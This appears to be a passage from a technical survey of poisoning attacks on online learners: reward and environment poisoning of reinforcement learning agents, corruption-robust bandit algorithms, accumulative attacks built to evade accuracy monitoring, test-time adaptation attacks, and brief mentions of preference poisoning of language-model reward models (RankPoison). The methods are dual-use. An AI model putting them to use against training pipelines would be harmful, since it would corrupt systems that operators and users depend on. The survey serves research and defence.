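A *non-adaptive* attacker changes rewards according to the agent's state and action but ignores what the agent has learned so far. This amounts to replacing the environment's rewards with a fixed set of false ones. The agent then learns the target policy at its own pace, and must try every action in every state to do so. In the experiments, it chose at random between two actions 10 per cent of the time, so it took the action it rated lower in 5 per cent of steps. The chance of four such steps being consecutive is 1 in 160,000. The time to explore a long row of states can therefore grow exponentially with the row's length.

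An *adaptive* attacker also reads the agent's table of values. The Fast Adaptive Attack of Zhang and colleagues handles one target state at a time, starting with the one furthest from where the agent begins. It uses false rewards to lead the agent to that state, then makes the agent prefer the desired action there. It then leads the agent to the next target state without disturbing the preferences it has already changed. For a small number of target states, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the environment. But the proven upper bound on that time rises steeply with the number of target states. With two actions and 10 per cent exploration, each additional target state multiplies one of the bound's two terms by 20.

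On the five-state example, the non-adaptive attack with $\Delta = 0.2$ left the agent's preferences wrong, from the attacker's point of view, for an average of 9,430 of 100,000 rounds. The Fast Adaptive Attack with $\Delta = 1$ left them wrong for an average of only 30.4 rounds. These figures exaggerate the benefit of watching the agent, because the adaptive attacker could also make changes five times as large. In a fairer test, both kinds of attacker had $\Delta = 2$, and the row varied in length from 3 to 12 states. As the row got longer, the time needed by the best non-adaptive attack found grew roughly exponentially, while the time needed by the adaptive attacks grew linearly. With $\Delta = 0.1$, watching the agent brought no benefit.

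The agent's learning rate of 0.9 also made fast attacks easier, since one altered reward almost overwrites an entry in the table. At a rate of 0.01, the attacker would need changes 90 times as large for the same immediate effect.

Zhang and colleagues also trained attack policies with TD3, the reinforcement learning method that Margiotta and colleagues later used against supervised learners. Trained from scratch, TD3 did not achieve all the target actions in any of four tests, probably because it rarely came across the target states. It did much better when used to refine the Fast Adaptive Attack. On the five-state row with $\Delta = 1$, the combination needed 13 rounds. In one task on a 10-by-10 grid, it cut the time from about 1,000 steps to 500.

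### Changing the environment

An attacker can sometimes change what happens after an action more easily than its reward. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a stock-control system, where supply and demand determine the next state. In the paper, the agent tries to maximise its average reward per step. The attacker knows the true environment but not the agent's algorithm, and can alter either the rewards or the probabilities of moving between states.

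To make a target policy optimal, the attacker must make it better than every alternative. With two actions and 100 states there are about $10^{30}$ alternatives. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to check only the 100 policies that differ from the target in a single state. If the attacker leaves the rewards of target actions alone, the best attack subtracts this amount from the reward of each other action $a$ in state $s$:

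$$\left[\frac{\rho' - \rho + \epsilon}{\mu'(s)}\right]_+$$

Here $\rho$ is the target policy's average reward, $\rho'$ is the average reward of a second policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and otherwise follows the target, and $\mu'(s)$ is the share of time the second policy spends in $s$. The margin $\epsilon$ is the amount by which the target's average reward should exceed the second policy's after the attack. For example, if the second policy's average reward is 0.1 higher than the target's before the attack, it spends a fifth of its time in $s$, and the margin is 0.1, the attacker must subtract 1.

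An attacker can always succeed by changing the rewards, but changing the transition probabilities may not work. If every state and action gives the same reward, for instance, no change to the probabilities can make one policy better than another. When an attack on the probabilities is possible, the attacker can make non-target actions lead more often to the state with the lowest value under the target policy.

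Which attack requires the smallest changes depends on whether the agent plans once or keeps learning. Rakhsha and colleagues tested a four-state environment in which the target policy was always to move right. When the agent planned once in an altered environment, the attacker could make much smaller changes if it could also alter the target actions. But when the agent learned online, the total change those attacks required grew in proportion to time, because the attacker had to keep altering the actions that the agent took at almost every step. Attacks that left the target actions alone also forced the agent to follow the target policy, but their average change per step fell towards zero because, as with bandits, an agent with low regret rarely takes actions that look inferior.

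*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020), a longer paper by the same group, considers an attacker who can manipulate both rewards and transitions.

### Environments that resist cheap attacks

An attacker can't always leave the target's rewards alone, because many agents generalise from one action to another. Suppose the shop's learner predicts each kettle's reward as a weighted sum of its features, and the seller's kettle lies exactly halfway between two rivals in every feature. Its predicted reward is then the average of theirs, so it can at best tie with them, whatever weights the attacker induces.

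Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, turn this idea into a test for environments whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a set of features. They look for false reward weights that leave the target policy's own rewards unchanged and make its actions beat all others by the largest possible margin. Finding that margin is a convex optimization problem. If the margin is positive, an attacker can steer any low-regret learner with total tampering that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If it is zero or negative, the tampering must grow in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a standard algorithm with no defences.

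Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also applied the test to deep reinforcement learning, after training a model to find features in which the environment is approximately linear. Environments that the test classed as vulnerable were much easier to poison than those it classed as robust. The guarantee doesn't extend to the original, nonlinear environments, so a developer could use the test to flag likely vulnerabilities but not to prove that an environment is safe.

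### When the attacker doesn't know the environment

Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, attack deep agents without knowing how the environment works. These agents use *policy gradient* methods, which adjust a neural network that gives the probability of each action. In every iteration the agent collects a batch of states, actions and rewards, then updates its policy. The attacker can alter one of the three before the update. At iteration $k$ of $K$, it would like to solve

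$$\min \; \sum_{j=k}^{K} \lambda_j\, L_A(\pi_{j+1}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_{j+1} = \arg\max_\pi J(\pi, \pi_j, \tilde O_j)$$

while altering at most $C$ iterations, each by no more than a fixed amount. Here $\pi_j$ is the agent's policy, $\tilde O_j$ is the altered batch and $J$ is the agent's own objective. The attacker's loss $L_A$ is either the agent's expected reward or the distance to a target policy, and $\lambda_j$ is the weight on each iteration.

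This is the bilevel problem of batch poisoning repeated over time, with the further difficulty that later batches don't exist yet and depend on the policy the attack produces. Sun and colleagues therefore split it into two decisions:

- **How to attack.** The attacker looks for the change to the current batch that does most damage to the next policy. To estimate that damage, it trains its own network to predict future rewards from the original data, since the agent's own predictions come from altered data.
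- **When to attack.** The attacker compares the next policy with and without the change, and goes ahead only if the difference is large by the standards of earlier iterations. With 30 attacks and 100 iterations left, it attacks if the difference is in the top 30 per cent so far.

The attack is greedy in that it considers only the next policy update, but it accounts for the rewards that the policy will earn later in the environment. An attacker who considered only immediate rewards might help the agent by steering it towards an action that gives little reward now but leads to a much better state.

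Sun and colleagues tested attacks on four policy gradient algorithms in five simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a two-legged figure walk, and averaged the results over ten runs. The full attack reduced rewards more than random changes did, which sometimes improved the agent's performance. In almost all cases, it also reduced rewards more than a version with randomly chosen attack times. The attack still worked, though less well, when the attacker knew the learning algorithm but had to reconstruct the policy by imitation. Choosing at each iteration whether to alter states, actions or rewards could do much more damage than always altering the same one.

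In two of the tasks, the attack also taught agents to keep moving right. An earlier method, which shifts each observed state until the agent favours the target action, mostly failed even with much larger changes. It was designed for agents that always take their preferred action. A policy gradient agent that gives the target action a probability of 0.51 takes other actions 49 per cent of the time.

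### Simpler rules and human preferences

Some recent attacks on deep agents use much simpler rules. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a study of wireless networks, considers an attacker who reverses the sign of the reward, or multiplies it by a factor below 1, whenever the agent's estimated value exceeds a threshold, so that the agent learns to avoid what works. This attack needs no planning, but it can only make the agent worse and can't teach it a chosen policy.

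Other attacks target agents that train on a fixed record of past behaviour. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the Policy Contrast Attack, which makes successful behaviour in the record look poor and poor behaviour look successful, without the attacker needing to know the learning algorithm.

When people's preferences supply the reward, an attacker can corrupt those preferences without altering a numerical reward. Developers of language models commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a reward model on the results. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes RankPoison, an attack on that reward model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies batch poisoning, where all the comparisons exist before training starts. If a system kept collecting comparisons from its users, an attacker could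 also see how the model had changed before submitting the next one.

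## What can a learner guarantee when part of its feedback is corrupted?

The previous section described an attacker who could make a bandit that uses UCB1 lose about 399,000 by changing rewards by at most 1,660 units in total. Other bandit algorithms have proven limits on such losses. The best of these limits is what the learner would have lost on uncorrupted data plus a fixed multiple of the total tampering, called the *corruption budget*, $C$. Most of the proofs depend on what the attacker sees before acting, or on whether the learner knows $C$.

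### Why some loss is unavoidable

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced the standard model. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner sets a probability for each arm.
2. Every arm generates an honest reward.
3. The attacker, who sees these rewards, the probabilities and everything from earlier rounds, replaces any rewards it likes.
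4. The learner draws an arm at random and receives that arm's reward, which may be false.

The attacker therefore commits before it knows which arm the learner will draw. Its budget counts the largest change in each round, even if the learner draws a different arm and never sees that change:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_i \big|\tilde r_t(i) - r_t(i)\big|$$

In round $t$, arm $i$'s reward is $r_t(i)$ before corruption and $\tilde r_t(i)$ after it. The learner's regret is $\sum_t (\mu^* - \mu_{i_t})$, where $\mu^*$ is the best arm's mean reward before corruption and $\mu_{i_t}$ is the same mean for the arm drawn in round $t$.

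No learner can keep this regret below the order of $C$. Lykouris and colleagues consider two arms whose means differ by 1, and an attacker who makes them look identical for the first $C$ rounds. The learner can only guess, so it loses $C/2$ on average. A smaller gap gives the same result. The two kettles' means differ by 0.4, so making them look alike uses 0.4 of the attacker's budget per visitor. The budget lasts for $C/0.4$ visitors, and a shop that guesses loses an average of 0.2 on each, or $C/2$ in total. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) point out in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* that knowing $C$ in advance doesn't help.

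This argument counts only honest rewards. If altered rewards count too, algorithms built for fully adversarial rewards, such as Exp3, keep regret on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ no matter how large $C$ is. Gupta and colleagues explain that on examples like this one, such algorithms offset their losses in honest rounds with gains in altered ones. But a shop gains nothing from a fake visitor's approval, so it should count only honest rewards.

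### Layers that learn at different speeds

Lykouris and colleagues start from an algorithm called active arm elimination, which tries the arms in rotation and permanently drops any arm whose average reward is clearly below another's. An attacker can make it drop the best arm by corrupting only the first few rounds, on the order of $\log T$ of them. The algorithm never tries that arm again, so it can't correct the mistake.

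After $n$ pulls of an arm, tampering that totals $C$ can have moved the arm's average by at most $C/n$. If $C$ is known, the learner can protect against this by adding $C/n$ to its usual margin of error. The wider margin makes the learner slow to drop bad arms, even when nobody is attacking.

The main algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues works without being given $C$. It runs about $\log_2 T$ copies of the elimination algorithm, called layers, and in each round selects layer $\ell$ to choose the arm with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Layer 1 handles about half the visitors, so it learns quickly but is easy to mislead. Layer 11 handles about one visitor in 2,048. If an attacker adds 1,660 units of corruption without knowing which layer will be selected, less than one unit on average falls in layer 11's rounds. Whenever a layer drops an arm, all the faster layers must drop it too, so the slower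 layers correct the faster ones' mistakes.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is

$$O\left(\sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{K C \log(KT/\delta) + \log T}{\Delta_i}\,\log(KT/\delta)\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of arms, $i^*$ is the best arm and $\Delta_i$ is the gap between its mean and that of arm $i$. The weakness of this bound is that $C$ is multiplied by everything else. For the two kettles, a million visitors, $C = 1{,}660$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound comes to about 2.5 million even if the hidden constant is 1. The shop can't lose more than 400,000. Layer 11 would handle only about 490 of the million visitors, too few for it to drop either kettle.

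### Starting again with fresh estimates

Gupta and colleagues removed the multiplication with an algorithm called BARBAR, for "Bad Arms get Recourse". It never drops an arm. It works in epochs of increasing length, and in epoch $m$ it draws arm $i$ about

$$n_i^m = \frac{\lambda}{(\hat\Delta_i^{\,m-1})^2}$$

times, in random order. Here $\hat\Delta_i^{\,m-1}$ is its estimate of the arm's gap from the epoch before, which it never allows to fall below $2^{-(m-1)}$, and $\lambda$ is a constant. An arm that looks bad gets few draws but always gets some. At the end of the epoch, the algorithm estimates every gap again from that epoch's rewards alone.

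The random order prevents a committed attacker from aiming at the draws of one arm. If an epoch has $N$ rounds and the attacker spends $C_m$ units in it, each arm's average shifts by at most about $2C_m/N$, apart from ordinary noise. A false estimate affects the number of draws in the next epoch, and its influence then fades because the algorithm discards old data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is

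$$O\left(KC + \sum_{i\ne i^*} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}\,\log\!\Big(\frac{K}{\delta}\log T\Big)\right)$$

The corruption now adds to the ordinary regret instead of multiplying it. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), this additive form has become the standard benchmark. The factor $K$ comes from a worst case in which the attacker corrupts a whole epoch so that every arm looks equally good. The algorithm then spends a much longer epoch trying them all equally often.

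Under such a bound, an attacker who wants regret proportional to $T$ needs a budget proportional to $T$. The attack on UCB1 lowered the rival's rewards by 0.6 on average, but only when the shop recommended the rival's kettle, and those recommendations soon became rare. An attacker who has to commit before the shop makes its recommendation, and can't predict it, must lower the rival's reward for every visitor. Over a million visitors, this takes a budget of 600,000, and just making the two kettles look equal takes 400,000.

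Making the attacker choose its corruption before the learner picks an arm protects only a learner that randomises. UCB1 picks its next arm by a fixed rule, so an attacker who has seen its past rewards can predict the choice and needs no more corruption than if it had seen the choice first. Lykouris and colleagues give this as the reason several refined versions of UCB are no safer.

Robustness also reduces performance when there is no attack. BARBAR's proof sets $\lambda = 1024\ln(8K\log_2 T/\delta)$, which is about 9,000 for the two kettles. With that value, and ignoring chance, BARBAR would recommend the worse kettle about 173,000 times to a million honest visitors and lose about 69,000 units. UCB1's guarantee limits such recommendations to about 700. A smaller constant would probably work in practice, but the proof wouldn't cover it. The theorem is therefore more useful for describing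 how losses grow with $T$ and $C$ than for predicting how much a shop of this size would lose.

### If the attacker sees the choice first

An attacker inside the shop's computers could wait to see which kettle the shop recommends and then alter the response. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, study this stronger attacker. They count only changes to rewards that the learner actually receives:

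$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big|\tilde r_t(i_t) - r_t(i_t)\big|$$

For the same tampering, this total is never larger than the one Lykouris and colleagues use. But each unit of it can do far more damage, so identical-looking bounds in the two totals may offer very different protection.

If the learner doesn't know $C$, no additive guarantee of the earlier kind is possible. Wang, Zuo and colleagues adapt earlier results to show that if the learner's regret on honest data is at most $R_T$, some attack with a budget of order $R_T$ causes regret proportional to $T$. As in the attack on UCB1, the attacker makes the best arm look bad, and a learner with low regret on honest data soon rarely draws it.

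For a learner whose honest regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, the attacker therefore needs only a budget of order $\sqrt{T}$, which is 1,000 for a million visitors. The figure of 400,000 doesn't apply to this attacker, and an attack with a budget of around 1,660 is plausible again. Wang, Zuo and colleagues prove that any bound of the form $O(T^\alpha + C^\beta)$, with $\alpha$ between ½ and 1, must have $\beta \ge 1/\alpha$. Their algorithm for unknown $C$ achieves $\tilde O(\sqrt{KT} + KC^2)$, where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. A learner that accepted honest regret of order $T^{3/4}$, about 32,000 here, could at best withstand a budget of the same order.

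If the learner does know $C$, the simple elimination algorithm with wider margins works even against this attacker. Lykouris and colleagues had already proposed it, but Wang, Zuo and colleagues prove a tighter bound:

$$O\left(\sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i} + KC\right)$$

They also show that an attacker who sees the chosen arm before corrupting the feedback can always cause regret of order $KC$. For an attacker who must commit before seeing the arm, work after BARBAR has reduced the extra regret to order $C$. Seeing the arm first can therefore multiply the damage by $K$, the number of arms.

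Applying this algorithm's rules to the two kettles shows how much it helps to know the attacker's budget. If the shop knows that the budget is 1,660 units, then with 95 per cent probability it drops the worse kettle after at most about 18,200 recommendations and loses at most about 7,300 units. With no attack, it would still lose about 4,200 units because of its caution. If it allowed for a budget of more than about 63,000 units, the same calculation would no longer guarantee that it dropped the worse kettle within a million visitors.

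In practice a shop would have to guess $C$. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) notes that an overestimate is safe but can raise the regret bound. It also confirms that a learner can't in general achieve the rate for a known budget when the budget is unknown and the attacker sees the action.

The kettle seller who sends fake visitors is closer to the weaker attacker, because the seller pays for each visit no matter which kettle the shop recommends. The seller therefore needed many more false responses than someone who could intercept rewards.

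### Giving less weight to unfamiliar options

A shop with thousands of products can't learn about each one separately. In a *linear contextual bandit*, the learner describes each option by a vector $x$ of $d$ features and predicts its reward as a weighted sum of them. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) points out that elimination doesn't carry over to this setting, because the options can change with every visitor and may be infinite in number.

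The usual algorithm, OFUL, fits the weights by regression and picks the option with the highest predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is proportional to

$$\|x\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_s x_s x_s^\top$$

where the $x_s$ are the options chosen so far and $\lambda$ is now the strength of regularisation. This quantity is large for options unlike any the learner has tried. A false reward for such an option also distorts the fit most, since there is little honest data to counteract it. Earlier analyses widened every margin to allow for the worst distortion, which led to a term of order $C\sqrt{T}$ in the regret.

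He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, give each observation the weight

$$w = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\alpha}{\|x\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}}\right\}$$

in the regression, and calculate $\Sigma$ with the same weights. One unit of corruption can then move the estimate by at most $\alpha$, on the scale the algorithm uses for its margins, and $C$ units by at most $\alpha C$. They set $\alpha$ in proportion to $\sqrt{d}/C$, so that all the tampering together has about as much effect as ordinary noise. For the two kettles and a budget of 1,660, the first response about each kettle would have a weight of only about 0.0004. The weights rise as data accumulate. The learner loses some information, but with $d$ features there are only $d$ independent directions to become familiar with, so the extra regret is limited.

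With their recommended settings, the theorem gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$O\big(dR\sqrt{T}\,\iota + dC\,\iota^{3/2}\big), \qquad \iota = \log\frac{1 + T L^2 S^2/R^2}{\delta}$$

Here $R$ measures the noise, $L$ bounds the lengths of the feature vectors, and $S$ bounds the length of the true weight vector. He and colleagues simplify the bound to $\tilde O(d\sqrt{T} + dC)$ and cite lower bounds that match both terms up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds against an attacker who sees the chosen option and its uncorrupted reward before corrupting the feedback.

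The learner again needs to know $C$. If it uses a guess $\bar C$ instead, its regret is $\tilde O(dR\sqrt{T} + d\bar C)$ when the true budget is at most $\bar C$, but may be proportional to $T$ when the budget is larger. He et al. prove that any learner with regret $R_T$ in the absence of corruption fails at a budget of order $R_T/d$, so no method of guessing $C$ would solve the problem. If the attacker commits first, however, they note that the learner no longer needs to know $C$ if their algorithm is combined with COBE, a method by Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2022) for choosing among learners with different assumed budgets.

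### Newer bounds for linear bandits

He and colleagues assume that uncorrupted rewards follow one fixed rule. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, let an adversary change that rule every round and corrupt the reward after seeing the action. Algorithms designed for changing rewards usually divide each observed reward by the probability of the action that produced it. If the learner takes an action 1 per cent of the time, one unit of corruption in its reward counts as 100. When the attacker must choose the corruption before seeing the action, it affects that action's reward in only 1 per cent of rounds, which offsets the hundredfold increase on average. But an attacker who sees the action first can use its whole corruption budget in those rounds.

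Di and Gu replace this division with an estimate that limits the influence of any single reward. For $K$ actions and a known $C$, their regret is, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$O\Big(dC\log(dT) + \sqrt{dT\log(dT)\log(KT/\delta)}\Big)$$

For infinitely many actions they obtain $\tilde O(d\sqrt{T} + dC)$, which answers a question that *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Haolin Liu and colleagues, 2024) left open. The algorithm that achieves this bound isn't practical to run, because it has to cover the possible actions with a grid whose size grows exponentially with $d$. Against an attacker who commits before seeing the action, the best corruption term is of order $\sqrt{d}\,C$, so in linear bandits an attacker who sees the action first can do $\sqrt{d}$ times as much damage.

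The table compares the main results, leaving out factors logarithmic in $T$.

| Learner | Attacker sees the choice first? | Learner knows $C$? | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lykouris and colleagues | No | No | $(KC+1)\sum_i 1/\Delta_i$ |
| Gupta and colleagues | No | No | $KC + \sum_i 1/\Delta_i$ |
| Wang, Zuo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | $KC + \sum_i 1/\Delta_i$ |
| Wang, Zuo and colleagues | Yes | No | $\sqrt{KT} + KC^2$ |
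| He and colleagues | Yes | Yes | $d\sqrt{T} + dC$ |
| He and colleagues | Yes | No | $d\sqrt{T}$ if $C \le \sqrt{T}$, otherwise up to order $T$ |
| Di and Gu | Yes | Yes | $\sqrt{dT\log K} + dC$ |

*Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) defines $C$ differently, as a limit on the number of corrupted rounds, which the attacker picks in advance. Its regret bound is $\tilde O(\sqrt{TD(C + \log|\mathcal F|)})$, where $D$ measures the difficulty of the problem and $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. Because $C$ is multiplied by $T$ under the root, 1,660 corrupted rounds in a million give a regret bound of at least about 41,000 if $D$ is 1 or more.

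An attacker may also falsify feedback other than rewards, such as reports of how much of a resource the learner has used. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) studies this problem for a learner with limited resources, such as an advertising budget. Given an upper limit on the corruption, the learner's reported use never exceeds the resources available, and its true use exceeds them by at most the total falsification of resource use.

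### Learners that see every outcome

In *prediction with expert advice*, the learner receives feedback on every option, so unlike a bandit learner, it keeps getting data on options it has stopped choosing. For example, a shop that chooses among several sales forecasters can score all of them at the end of each week.

The classic algorithm, Hedge, gives each of $N$ experts a probability proportional to $\exp(-\eta_t \times \text{its total loss so far})$. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, analyses it with $\eta_t = \sqrt{8\log N / t}$ and proves that its expected regret is at most

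$$33 + \frac{100\log N}{\Delta} + 10\sqrt{\frac{C\log N}{\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best expert and the next. The algorithm needs to know neither $C$ nor $\Delta$, and the bound doesn't grow with $T$. Ito also proves that no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

A loss of order $\sqrt{C}$ is consistent with the earlier argument that a loss of order $C$ is unavoidable, because Ito counts the altered losses. This is appropriate if the attacker changes the forecasts themselves, since the shop then suffers the consequences. If the attacker changes only the scores that the shop sees, the honest losses are the ones to count. Regret on the honest losses can differ from regret on the altered losses by up to $2C$, and its best possible bound is $O(\log N/\Delta + C)$.

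The same distinction applies to bandits. Ito quotes a bound of $O(K\log T/\Delta + \sqrt{CK\log T/\Delta})$ for Tsallis-INF, an algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin, against an attacker who doesn't see the learner's chosen arm before corrupting the feedback. In *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, Zhao and Tan (2026) study how the factor in front of $\sqrt{C}$ behaves when the attacker can shift the reward rule itself. They find problems where the regret needed to identify the best action stays constant but, for large enough $C$ and $T$, some corruption still forces regret of order $\min\{\sqrt{T}, \sqrt{C/\Delta_{\min}}\}$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the gap between the two best actions. This is because the attacker needs little corruption to close a small gap, even if the problem was easy to learn without corruption. Zhao and Tan's algorithm nearly matches this dependence on the gap.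 They also construct a problem with infinitely many actions for which no algorithm can guarantee regret of order $\log T + \sqrt{C}$.

Underestimating $C$ can do lasting harm even without bandit feedback. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with $O(d)$ Regret* (2026) studies a learner that infers an expert's objective from the expert's choices. Given an upper limit on the corruption, its regret on honest rounds is at most a constant independent of $T$, plus six times that limit. The learner's regret on honest data is this low because the total distance it can ever move is finite. But this also means that an attacker who exceeds the limit can push it too far away to recover. Even if the attack then stops and all later feedback is honest, the learner's regret keeps growing in proportion to $T$.

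### Reinforcement learning

*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) extends the weighting of He and colleagues to reinforcement learning and allows nonlinear models of the rewards and the environment. Its regret bound has an additive corruption term. The method is computationally efficient only if the learner can solve the weighted regression efficiently.

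For environments with a finite number of states and unknown transition probabilities, *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves that regret is at most a constant times

$$U + \sqrt{UC} + H^{3/2}S^{7/2}A^{3/2}\log^2 T, \qquad U = \frac{H^2 S^4 A \log^2 T}{\Delta_{\min}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the number of episodes. As with BARBAR, the growth rates are more informative than the totals. With five states, two actions and five steps per episode, $U$ is about 6 million divided by $\Delta_{\min}$ after a million episodes, taking the constant as 1. If the reward per step is at most 1, the total reward is at most 5 million, so for any gap $\Delta_{\min}$ up to 1 the bound is uninformative for an environment of this size, with or without an attacker.

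## Do sequential attacks work on deep networks and language models?

The running-mean learner had one parameter, and the best attacks on a linear filter needed only two dimensions. ResNet-18, a small image network, has about 11 million parameters, and the language models in this section have between 1.7 and 8 billion. Dynamic programming would have to find the best action for every possible setting of those parameters, which is infeasible. An attacker can still calculate how each example affects the final model by working backwards through training, as Engstrom and colleagues did. But the attacker must then know the whole stream and re-run training each time they improve the plan.

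Attackers who act during training therefore simplify the problem by approximating the effect of an update with gradients, looking only one step ahead, or observing only part of the model, as in the last-layer tests of Margiotta and colleagues. Most attackers of language models choose a pattern of bad examples beforehand, without calculating anything from the model's state, and then observe the effect.

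### Preparing a model for one bad batch

A shop that retrains its filter all day will probably monitor its accuracy and stop training if accuracy falls. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, designed an attack to evade this monitoring. During a long *accumulative phase*, the attacker makes changes that barely affect accuracy but leave the model fragile. A *trigger batch* then makes accuracy fall in a single update, before anyone can react.

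Let $L$ be the loss on a separate validation set and $\ell(w, S)$ the loss on the trigger batch $S$. One small step on that batch changes the validation loss by about

$$L(w_{T+1}) - L(w_T) \;\approx\; -\eta\, \nabla L(w_T)^\top \nabla \ell(w_T, S)$$

Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, because an update that helps with one batch of photographs usually helps with others. Their inner product is then positive, so the loss falls. Poisoning only the trigger batch changes the second gradient, but the accumulative phase changes the weights $w_T$, on which both gradients depend, until the inner product is negative and training on even a clean batch raises the loss.

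At each step of this phase, the attacker alters the current batch so that its gradient lines up with the sum of two directions: the clean batch's own gradient, which keeps accuracy up, and the direction that lowers the product fastest when the learner steps along it. Ideally the attacker would evaluate the product at the weights the model will have when the trigger arrives. Those weights don't exist yet, so Pang and colleagues use the current ones and choose each step greedily.

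The attacker also has to know the current weights, which the kettle seller doesn't, and have the trigger batch ready from the beginning.

The main experiments trained ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 photographs. After 20,000 clean updates, the network's accuracy was 83.38 per cent. A thousand altered updates lowered it only to 82.09 per cent, but one further update on an honest trigger batch then cut it to 27.66 per cent. Poisoning one batch without any preparation cut accuracy from 83.38 to 72.07 per cent.

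These figures appear among the paper's tests of federated learning, where the attacker alters the gradients that participants send and not the images themselves. They also depend on *gradient clipping*, a common safeguard that shortens any gradient longer than a set limit:

| Limit on gradient length | Accuracy after one poisoned update (strongest version tried) | Accuracy after the accumulative phase and an honest trigger |
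| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.2% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 70.2% | 27.7% |
| 1 | 83.1% | 69.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 81.0% |

Without clipping, a single poisoned update reduces the network to guessing among ten classes, so the attacker doesn't need to prepare. With the tightest clipping limit, neither attack achieves much at these settings. Preparation matters at intermediate limits, where one update can't do enough damage alone. Clipping also slows ordinary training.

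Altering the images did far less damage. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to a tenth of its range, a poisoned batch alone lowered the network's accuracy by 2.9 points. With an accumulative phase and a trigger that the attacker kept refining, the final step lowered accuracy by 11.0 points, from 81.2 to 70.1 per cent. The largest drop in this set of tests, 12.0 points, also involved raising the momentum setting of the learner's optimiser from 0.9 to 1.1, which someone who only supplies data couldn't do. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell 12.0 points when the attacker altered every image in a batch and 6.2 points when the attacker altered a tenth of them.

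The accumulative phase thus made the last batch about four times as harmful, but the attacker had to alter a long run of earlier batches first. Comparing this attack with one poisoned batch tests how much damage can happen in a single step, though the two attackers have very different budgets. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023), which looks for ways to detect this attack, explains that spreading the poison over many model states helps the attacker avoid conspicuous changes to any example.

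### Models that adapt while in use

An image classifier trained on clear photographs does badly on foggy ones. *Test-time adaptation* lets a deployed model adjust by updating on the unlabelled images that users submit. A well-known method called TENT takes gradient steps that make the model's predictions more confident. Every query is also training data, so an attacker needs no access to a training set.

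Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, made models that adapt at test time misclassify a chosen benign image by placing malicious images in the same batch. When 5 per cent of the batch was malicious, the attack succeeded more than 92 per cent of the time on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial noise, blur and weather effects. The attacker had access to the model's weights and the other users' images.

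Many adaptation methods rescale the signals inside the network using their average and spread across the current batch, so a few strange images immediately change how the model processes the rest. In most of their experiments, Wu and colleagues designed the malicious images to exploit this rescaling and ignored the weight update. Their results are therefore better evidence that users who share a batch can harm one another than that an attacker can steer the weights over time.

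*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) varied when the poisoned samples arrived, mixing them evenly into the stream or putting them before or after a run of clean ones. Models that had already adapted to clean samples were still vulnerable.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that these earlier attackers had unrealistic advantages. Theirs knows only the model's architecture and original weights, which are often public, and never sees other users' queries. It keeps its own copy of the model and adjusts that copy to give the same outputs as the live one on the attacker's queries. It then uses the copy to design the next poisoned images. The table shows error rates on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, with the strongest of seven attacks on each method:

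| Adaptation method | Error without attack | Error under the strongest attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TENT | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| RPL | 21.0% | 72.4% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| TTAC | 17.4% | 34.0% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% |

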